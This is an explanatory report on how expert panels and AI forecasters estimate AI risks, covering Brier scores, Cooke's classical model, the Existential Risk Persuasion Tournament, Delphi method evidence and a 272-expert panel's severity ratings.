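Brier score = sum((p - o)²) / n

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three experts forecast the same ten possible incidents, and two of them happen:

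| Expert | Probabilities | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for all ten | Perfect | 0.16 |
| B | 50% for four, including the two that happen, and 0% for the rest | Perfect | 0.10 |
| C | 90% for the two that happen and 70% for the rest | Poor | 0.39 |

Expert C has the worst score, but is the only one who ranked the two real incidents above all the others. C would therefore be the best choice for a company that needs a ranked list, but a bad one for a company setting aside money for losses, because C's probabilities imply more than seven incidents and only two happened.

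Brier scores are comparable only when forecasters answer similar questions. If 1% of events happen, someone who gives every event a 1% chance scores about 0.01 without being able to tell which ones will happen. On ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records), the superforecasters scored 0.081 in October 2025 and the AI model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

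### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's "classical model" tests experts on questions with known answers, then gives more weight to those who do well. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that researchers used it throughout the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, and in public health and aviation safety. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain the procedure in *Expert Elicitation*.

Researchers first write two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones they need answered. The test questions come from the same field, and the experts don't know the answers, but the researchers do or soon will.

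An expert gives three values for each question. For example, an expert might estimate the number of automated vehicle crashes that regulators will record next year as 900, 1,300 and 2,500. The expert is then giving a 5% chance that the true number is below 900, a 50% chance that it is below 1,300 and a 95% chance that it is below 2,500. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, about 90% of the true answers over many questions should fall between the lowest and highest values.

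The researchers then calculate a calibration score, which Cooke prefers to call statistical accuracy. It is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. With ten questions, such an expert has a 7% chance of seeing three or more answers fall outside the 90% ranges, and only a 0.2% chance of seeing five or more. The full score also uses the middle value. The three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers. If p is the expected share in an interval and s is the actual share, the score is:

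statistical accuracy = probability that chi-squared (3 degrees of freedom) is at least 2n × sum(s × ln(s/p))

The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. An expert who says that between 5% and 10% of a population has been exposed to a hazard gives more information than one who says between 3% and 90%. The researchers weight each expert in proportion to the product of the two scores. They usually also set a minimum for statistical accuracy, chosen to give the best combined result, and ignore experts below it.

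Here is how two invented experts would compare after ten test questions, before any minimum:

| | Expert D | Expert E |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the four intervals | 1, 5, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.71 | 0.014 |
| Information | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Product | 0.57 | 0.034 |
| Weight | 94% | 6% |

Expert E gives three times as much information but gets far less weight. This is typical, because information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, while statistical accuracy can differ by a factor of thousands, so greater precision can't make up for poor accuracy.

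### How real experts scored

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, collected 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015, on subjects such as ice sheets and invasive fish. Each study had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions.

In their 2018 analysis of these studies, Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of the 320 experts (27%) had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. If all 320 had been perfectly calibrated, about 16 would have scored below that level by chance. The actual number was 233, and about a third of the experts scored below 0.0001.

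Most panels still had at least one expert worth listening to. In about 80% of the studies, at least one expert scored above 0.05, and in about two-thirds, two or more did. These experts are hard to identify without a test. Experts' ratings of one another follow years of experience and publication records but not performance on test questions. An organiser who recruits a panel by reputation therefore has little assurance that its members can judge probabilities.

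### Do performance weights beat a simple average?

On the test questions used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. That comparison favours performance weights, because the same answers determine both the weights and the result. A fair comparison needs other questions, ideally the target questions that researchers consulted the experts about, but the answers to those rarely become known.

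Earlier researchers removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked how well the weighted panel predicted the missing answer. Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

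Colson and Cooke argue that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so the combined forecast is 50%. If a researcher removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. When the researcher tests this forecast on the missing tail, it gives tails a 32% chance. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the weighted forecast always gives the missing result a 32% chance.

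Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the other 20% to check the result, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of them doing better in at least 26 would be about 0.001. Cooke invented the model he was testing, but he and Colson used another team's code for the comparison, correcting some errors in it.

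The overall score multiplies information by statistical accuracy. The weighted panels scored higher because they were more precise, giving about twice as much information as the equally weighted panels, although their statistical accuracy was about a quarter lower. An organisation that is mainly worried about an unexpected disaster might reasonably prefer the wider ranges from equal weights.

### Test questions and small panels

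If the test questions are poorly chosen, the weights are meaningless. Colson and Cooke advise against general knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people, and the answers don't predict how well experts judge their own field. For a panel on AI accidents, predicting the number of automated vehicle crashes next year would be a reasonable test. A panel on AI-assisted biological weapons has no similar event to count. Its organisers could ask about laboratory results or AI test scores, but doing well on those may not mean an expert can judge what terrorists will attempt.

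Most of the studies had only about ten test questions. Removing a single question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more, so the weights depend heavily on which questions the researchers asked. Holding back 20% of ten questions leaves only two for checking the result. Colson and Cooke can draw a conclusion about the method from 33 studies, but two questions are too few to tell whether the weights helped in any single study. In one study, labelled San Diego, performance weights beat equal weights on the original questions but scored less than half as well on the questions held back.

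When each expert had a fixed weight, 15 of the 33 studies gave all the weight to one expert, usually because adding anyone else made the result worse. Smaller panels did no worse than larger ones. The success of performance weights had a correlation of 0.50 with the accuracy of the best expert, but almost no correlation with the number of experts or test questions.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on nuclear war, pandemics, AI and related subjects. Participants forecast a range of dangers, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts in teams. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. For questions about the distant future, they rewarded participants who correctly predicted what other participants would say. This encourages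 careful thought, but it can also reward people for predicting a consensus that is wrong.

The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the overall results, and the table adds the figures for AI. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humans die within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Median domain expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
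| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts gave an AI catastrophe more than five times the probability that the superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments.

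Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually concerned about these dangers.

A good forecasting record doesn't guarantee a low estimate either. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that 13 members of Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A takeover might not kill 10% of humanity, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference in definition may not fully explain such a large gap.

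Question wording can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this, but the tournament included no test of it.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

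By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute compared them with the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had greatly underestimated AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
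|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat these four results as yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Four results aren't enough to measure calibration, especially since they all have the same cause, faster progress in language models. But the errors were in the direction that matters most for safety, because a company that relied on either group would have expected less capable systems and had less time to prepare for them.

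Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their advantage on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of the subject.

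Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly.

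The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat assuming no change, but it didn't beat extrapolating the trend. For common AI harms, forecasts based on past incident counts could therefore be hard for an expert panel to beat.

### Newer panels and AI forecasters

The institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth round, in June 2026, when the panel again answered a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Comparing the answers can show whether people changed their minds, but not whether they became more accurate. The same round also asked about the length of tasks that AI systems will soon be able to complete, and researchers can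 check those forecasts much earlier.

Misuse forecasts often depend on such predictions. In 2025 the institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI system matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most specialists didn't expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, but results from the test's developers suggested that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. The 1.5% estimate is hard to check, but if the specialists still believed it, their mistake about AI progress had led them to understate the current risk by a factor of five.

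AI systems can also make forecasts. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, typical questions in the spring 2026 comparison were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led a team of selected bots by 0.26 points per question that summer, compared with 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap is a statistical tie, because a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good. The professionals still took the top four individual places. The choice of bots mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

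The institute reported a similar result in July 2026. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it could not distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which are often about one-off events. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

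AI forecasters could estimate the probabilities of hundreds of AI risks and update them every week for little money. Researchers could then build a track record of the forecasts' accuracy on common harms much faster than with a human panel. For rare disasters, AI forecasts would be as hard to check as human ones, because there would be almost no outcomes to compare them with.

### Does accuracy carry over to rare or distant harms?

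In the 2022 tournament, the institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. The short-term results therefore don't favour either the people who are worried about extinction or those who aren't. They also don't show that good short-term forecasters are bad at long-term forecasting.

Even waiting until 2100 might not show whether the experts or the superforecasters were closer to the truth. Suppose someone thinks the experts' 12% and the superforecasters' 2.13% are equally likely to be the true chance of an AI catastrophe by then. If none happens, the odds in favour of the lower figure rise only from even to about 1.11 to 1, because that outcome was likely under both estimates.

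Researchers can test small probabilities if they have many unrelated events. If an expert gives each of 300 unrelated incidents a 1% chance, about three should happen. If ten happen, the expert has almost certainly underestimated the risk. But AI incidents are often related, since a flaw in one widely used model could cause dozens of them at once. Researchers also don't have hundreds of separate cases in which to test forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

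Colson and Cooke cite Morgan's warning that experts may have no ability to predict outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour. Those outcomes would include a criminal's choice of attack.

A good forecasting record is strong evidence of accuracy on similar questions in the near future. An expert who correctly forecast last year's deepfake fraud complaints deserves more weight on next year's. The same record is weak evidence of accuracy on the risk of a large-scale cyberattack, and even weaker evidence of accuracy on the risk of extinction.

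### Can a good order survive poor calibration?

Experts can rank risks correctly without estimating their probabilities accurately. An expert who gives every risk twice its true probability still puts them in the right order. Some of the disagreement in the 2022 tournament was probably about the overall level of the risks rather than their order, since people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war.

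The estimates for extinction by 2100 fit this pattern. Nuclear experts gave nuclear war a 0.55% chance of causing extinction, and superforecasters gave it 0.074%. AI experts gave AI a 3% chance, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%. The experts' estimates were therefore seven to eight times the superforecasters' for both risks. Extinction from AI was about 5.5 times as likely as extinction from nuclear war by the experts' estimates, and about 5 times as likely by the superforecasters'. The disagreement about the probabilities didn't change the order of the two risks, though both groups could be making the same mistake.

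Weighting experts differently may also leave the order unchanged. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes in which nine experts had statistical accuracy scores from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Performance weighting gave seven of them no weight. The remaining two put the median annual loss at $106 million for sport fishing, $27 million for water users and $5.3 million for commercial fishing. Equal weighting gave similar medians, and the gaps between them are large, so the order was probably the same. The main difference was that the equally weighted uncertainty ranges were 34% wider on average.

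The ranking is less reliable when experts misjudge some risks more than others. Suppose a company faces a 10% chance each year of a data leak that would cost $10 million, and a 0.1% chance of a critical infrastructure failure that would cost $500 million. The expected harm is $1 million a year for the leak and $500,000 for the failure. An expert who gets the leak right but puts the failure at 1% still ranks the two correctly by probability. But when the company multiplies by cost, the failure's expected harm becomes $5 million, and it moves to the top of the list. An expert who underestimates rare disasters would cause the opposite error, and the company would have few past disasters to check either estimate against.

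## Does the Delphi method make expert panels more accurate?

An organiser can let experts learn from one another before combining their answers, instead of giving some experts more weight. The Delphi method does this without a meeting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed it around 1950. In an early project funded by the US Air Force, military experts judged which American industrial sites the Soviet Union might attack, according to *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*. Dalkey and Helmer, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, give the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". But a panel can reach a consensus without becoming more accurate, so researchers have to test for both.

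### What the four features do

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list four features of the Delphi method: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary. Experts fill in a questionnaire privately, so nobody knows which answer came from a famous professor or from the boss. Between rounds, the organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, which gives quiet members as much influence as those who would dominate a meeting. Experts can then change their minds without losing face. The organiser takes the mean or median of the final answers, so the panel can finish even if some experts still disagree.

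In the classic Delphi method, the experts also help choose the questions, and anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's explains why. Laboratory studies usually leave out both steps.

### Dalkey's experiments

In 1968 Norman Dalkey tested the method at RAND, mainly on students from the University of California, Los Angeles. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make informed guesses, which Dalkey could check. After each round they saw the group's median and the range of the middle half of its answers, then answered again.

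The median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. The gains were generally small. Feedback seems to have mattered, because when Dalkey had two groups answer again without feedback, their medians improved on 13 questions and got worse on 16. He also compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion in groups of five. Delphi was more accurate on 13 questions and discussion on seven, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

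Dalkey explained much of the improvement by dividing each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answers, and "swingers", who changed them. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate. As the swingers moved towards the group average, they pulled that average closer to the holdouts and usually closer to the truth. This improves accuracy only if the holdouts know more than the swingers. If they are merely stubborn, the same process makes the panel less accurate.

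How far the students moved also depended mainly on their distance from the median, and much less on their distance from the truth. Dalkey concluded that there had been "too much convergence". In the first round, closer agreement went with a smaller average error. In the second, the median's error was larger than the same amount of agreement would have implied in the first. First-round agreement is therefore a better guide to a panel's accuracy than later agreement.

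### How often Delphi wins

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed the experiments that followed. Delphi was more accurate than the simple average of separate experts' answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary group meetings, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two.

Some of the 12 results in Delphi's favor are weak. Rowe and Wright report that only five studies found a significant gain in accuracy, and two of those may describe the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or by a margin that wasn't significant. The last two found an advantage only for certain questions or panels. The two results against Delphi were fairly clear. It made one set of groups less accurate on seven of eight questions and another on three of four. This count also doesn't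 measure how large the gains were, and the reviewers warn that the gain may not justify the time and expense.

Some of Delphi's benefit may come before the experts see any feedback. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, Sniezek (1989) had existing work groups forecast sales using four methods. The first round of Delphi was among the changes that most improved accuracy. Rowe and Wright suggest that people may think harder when they expect others to see their answers. If so, an organiser could get part of the benefit from a single round by telling experts that the group will see their answers.

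### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose seven experts estimate how many data leaks from AI assistants a regulator will record next year, and the true number is 50. The table shows what happens if each expert moves halfway towards the median, or if the two most extreme experts leave and the others keep their answers.

| | Answers | Range | Median | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 4, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28, 36 | 32 | 20 | 30 |
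| Second round, all seven experts | 12, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24, 28 | 16 | 20 | 30 |
| Second round, two experts gone | 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | 16 | 20 | 30 |

In both cases the spread halves, but the median is as wrong as before. When all seven experts stay, the one who said 36 starts closest to the truth but moves away from it, because all they learn is that most of the others gave lower numbers. A reader who calculated a standard error from the spread would get about 4 in the first round and 2 in the second, and would wrongly think the panel had become twice as precise.

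Rowe and Wright note that experts tend to drop out after each round. If the least informed experts leave, accuracy should improve, but those who leave may instead be the busiest or tired of disagreeing. An organiser can separate changes of mind from the effect of dropouts by publishing the first-round answers of only those experts who finished.

### Sackman's critique and the replies

RAND itself published the best-known attack on the method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) argued that Delphi produces agreement through group pressure. He compared it with an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, in which people looked at a fixed point of light in a dark room. The light seemed to drift, and people judging alone disagreed about how far. When they heard one another's answers, their estimates quickly converged but were still wrong.

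Sackman also cited a 1938 study by McGregor, who asked 246 people to predict the membership of the US Communist Party. With no information, the middle half of their guesses ran from 100,000 to 1 million. McGregor then gave them figures for earlier years that were five times too high, and the middle half narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000. People who saw the correct figures predicted about 35,000. The false figures produced close agreement on a number far too high, but they must have improved the guesses of the 30% who had first said a million or more. McGregor also presented the numbers as facts, which may be more persuasive than other people's opinions.

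Real panels can also agree on a wrong answer. In a Delphi study of the 1952 US presidential election, seven panellists converged over four rounds on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower. One election is weak evidence against the method, but it shows that repeated rounds don't guarantee a correct answer.

Other objections concerned the questions. Sackman timed himself on a 207-item Delphi questionnaire and spent an average of 19 seconds on each item. Speed isn't always a problem, since Dalkey's students did best with about 30 seconds per question, but they were answering simple factual questions. Sackman also complained that forecasts of the "widespread use" of a technology are too vague to check, so experts may agree on a date while imagining different events.

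He thought the comparisons with meetings were also unfair. In a study by Campbell, Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of 16 economic forecasts and less accurate on two. But Campbell's discussion groups had no leader and had to follow a fixed timetable. Dalkey picked his discussion leaders at random. An experienced chair might have produced better results.

Sackman recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until researchers had established its validity. The replies filled an issue of the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. According to *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978), Olaf Helmer, one of the method's inventors, called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested mostly on misconceptions, though he accepted that Delphi was open to many justified criticisms. Twiss said that Sackman's conclusions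 lacked empirical support. Sackman had written that he was suggesting, not proving, that most Delphi results were unreliable. OBrien reviewed the evidence and found that the method's validity had still not been established after 25 years.

Later defenders of Delphi blamed the unfavourable results on the experiments. Rowe, Wright and Bolger argued in *Delphi* (1991) that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original method. Rowe and Wright later compared such tests to racing a Pekinese against a cat to find out whether dogs are faster than cats. The argument is reasonable, but it also weakens the favourable evidence, because if students exchanging medians aren't a fair test of Delphi, their 12 wins are little evidence that it makes a panel of specialists more accurate.

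### Medians, reasons and discussion

Experts who see only the panel's median learn that others disagree but not why. In 1996, Rowe and Wright compared three groups: one answered again without feedback, one saw averages, and one saw other people's reasons without the averages. Accuracy improved most in the group that saw reasons. Its members changed their forecasts less often, but their changes tended to move towards the truth. Members of the other two groups made larger changes that didn't tend to improve accuracy.

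In the data leak example, the expert who said 36 might know that a large company is about to give an AI assistant access to its customer records. If the organiser passes on that reason, the other six can judge whether it matters and raise their estimates, but they won't learn about it if they receive only the median.

Dalkey's earlier experiment found no gain in accuracy from sharing reasons. His students knew few facts about telephones in Africa, so their reasons mostly added more opinion. Sharing reasons probably helps more when panel members know different things. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend that organisers collect reasons from every expert, since people who give the same number can have different reasons for it.

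The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds discussion among the experts. Hemming sets out the steps in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. Organisers recruit a diverse group, and each member investigates the question alone and gives a private estimate. The members then see the group's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator. Each member gives a second, anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. Discussion can bring out facts and clear up ambiguous wording, while the anonymous second estimate lets members ignore the most forceful speakers.

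In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) tested IDEA on geopolitical events whose outcomes later became known. They report that it performed well against other methods. This test is more relevant than one using almanac questions because nobody could have looked up the answers.

Older evidence on discussion between private estimates is mixed. The nominal group technique also has members estimate, talk and estimate again. In the studies that Rowe and Wright collected, the technique beat Delphi twice, lost once and showed no notable difference three times. In *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, Wright and Rowe conclude that opinion changes after group deliberation are most likely to be appropriate when a group has varied members and protects minority opinions.

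### Why a bigger panel stops helping

Averaging removes errors that differ from one expert to the next, but not errors that the experts share. Suppose each expert's error has variance s², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. For a panel of n experts, the variance of the mean's error is:

variance = r × s² + (1 - r) × s² / n

As the panel grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same, so the variance approaches r × s² however many experts join. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the variance) when a single expert's is 10:

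| Panel size | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

A panel of ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 is more accurate than a panel of any size whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. An organiser with ten security engineers would therefore probably gain more by adding a fraud investigator and a hospital safety officer than by adding 90 more engineers. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that each expert's errors average out to zero over many questions. If every expert underestimates AI progress, as most forecasters did in the 2022 tournament, that bias adds to the panel's error.

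Studies of panel size fit this pattern, though they are small. Rowe and Wright cite one that compared panels of five, seven, nine and 11 people and another that compared three, seven and 11. Neither found a clear difference in accuracy. Rowe and Wright recommend using between five and 20 experts with varied knowledge. Dalkey found that error was still falling as groups grew to 29 people, but he formed those groups by randomly drawing first-round answers, which people gave before feedback could make their errors more alike.

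MIT's Delphi study had 272 experts, enough to describe fairly precisely what such experts believe. But a large panel does not correct mistakes that most of its members share.

### From almanac questions to new risks

The best evidence for Delphi comes from questions where some panel members already know part of the answer. In one study that Rowe and Wright describe, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on other questions. In another, students predicting football scores gained more from Delphi when they knew more about the game. For a new AI risk, nobody on the panel may have the missing knowledge, and the members who refuse to change their answers may simply be those with the strongest views.

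Some results are even less encouraging for forecasts. One study found Delphi more accurate than discussion on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasting questions, although the forecasting questions may just have been harder. Another found that Delphi rounds improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. With a new technology, the main uncertainty is often whether a harm will occur at all.

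Researchers have rarely checked a real Delphi forecast against what happened. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes one check, of a forecast made in 1969. The researchers recontacted the original panel and found that its predictions had been too optimistic and that many members had become disillusioned with the project. A single case can't show how Delphi forecasts usually turn out, and the study didn't compare the panel with experts who had worked separately.

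These experiments also mostly scored estimates of single quantities, so they provide little evidence about whether feedback improves rankings of risks.

An organiser could test this by including a few questions that can be checked within a year, such as how many fraud complaints in each of several categories will mention AI. If the second-round ranking of those categories matched the later counts better than the first-round ranking did, the revisions would have made the panel more accurate on common harms.

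## What did the 272-expert panel find, and does it match the incident record?

The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected the most severe harm to come from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. Public incident records, by contrast, contain many scams and unreliable systems but very few cyberattacks. Both could be accurate, because the panel forecast how bad each harm might get by 2030, while the records count events already reported.

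### How the experts answered

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the three rounds in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk. Panel members came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

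Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. As a result, 163 people rated lack of transparency and only 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, publishes the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. Three of them are shown here:

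| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
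| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied. The researchers then calculated each risk's expected severity:

expected severity = sum(probability of each level × number of that level)

In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert assigns probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% to severity levels 1 to 5. Multiplying each probability by its level gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to an expected severity of 2.55.

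### The top five

The main results assume that governments and companies keep acting as they do now. The last column below is calculated from the two published figures and gives the average level of harm if no catastrophe happens.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Expected severity | Probability of catastrophe (95% interval) | Average level without catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 3.08 |
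| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 3.19 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 3.09 |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 3.13 |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 3.21 |

The order of these five means very little because only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. If individual experts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and we treat the two groups of raters as separate, the standard error of the difference between dangerous capabilities and false information is about 0.12, more than twice the gap. Even if the true gap is 0.05 points, a new panel of the same size would reverse their order about one time in three.

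The study's summaries differ on which top risks they name. In the public version, MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a heading names the first three on the list as the most severe. The paper's executive summary names four but leaves out competitive dynamics, which tied for first.

The catastrophe probabilities separate the risks more clearly, with dangerous capabilities 8.7 percentage points above false information, about two and a half standard errors. False information is in the top five because experts expected its ordinary harms to be relatively serious, not because they thought it especially likely to cause a catastrophe. By probability of catastrophe it would rank seventh at best, since AI pursuing its own goals (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%) also scored higher.

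The probability of catastrophe is probably a better guide than expected severity for an organisation that wants to prevent as much harm as possible, because expected severity is not the same as expected harm.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. That count is approximate because some estimates are close to 10%, and the interval for false information, for instance, extends below it. The count also doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, which depends on how much the risks overlap. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But one event could fall under several risks. If developers racing one another release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, experts could count the deaths under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and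 governance failure. With complete overlap, the chance of any catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%, the highest estimate for a single risk.

The experts also rated each risk on the assumption that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. Expected severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, but the panel still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The order also changed, with competitive dynamics dropping to 7%. Environmental harm, which had the fewest raters, tied for the highest figure, 12%, with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

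The similar drops may partly reflect how people fill in such forms. One expert noticed a habit of lowering estimates by about five points and wondered how much cognitive bias affected the choice of a round number like 5% or 10%. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the safeguards short, so experts may also have imagined different policies.

### Who took part and what they rated

Experts rated only risks in their own fields, so different groups scored different risks. Someone who studies AI takeover may have chosen the subject because they fear it, while someone who investigates fraud may have been assigned to it. If so, takeover would score higher than fraud even if a mixed group would have rated them equally. The researchers acknowledge that experts may be especially concerned about their own areas. They also asked everyone a separate question about their top concerns, and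 the answers produced a partly different order.

Asking experts to rate risks outside their fields has problems too. A fraud investigator rating environmental harm might just repeat what they've read in the news. Researchers could measure how much scores depend on the rater's field by having some experts rate a few risks outside their own and comparing their scores with the specialists'.

Volunteers may also be more worried than other experts. The researchers tracked invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) took part. The rest of the panel came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. As a hypothetical example, if half of the 826 thought a catastrophe had a 25% chance and half thought 5%, their average estimate would be 15%. If 30% of the more worried half and 10% of the other half took part, the response rate would still be 20%, but the average estimate among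 those participants would rise from 15% to 20%.

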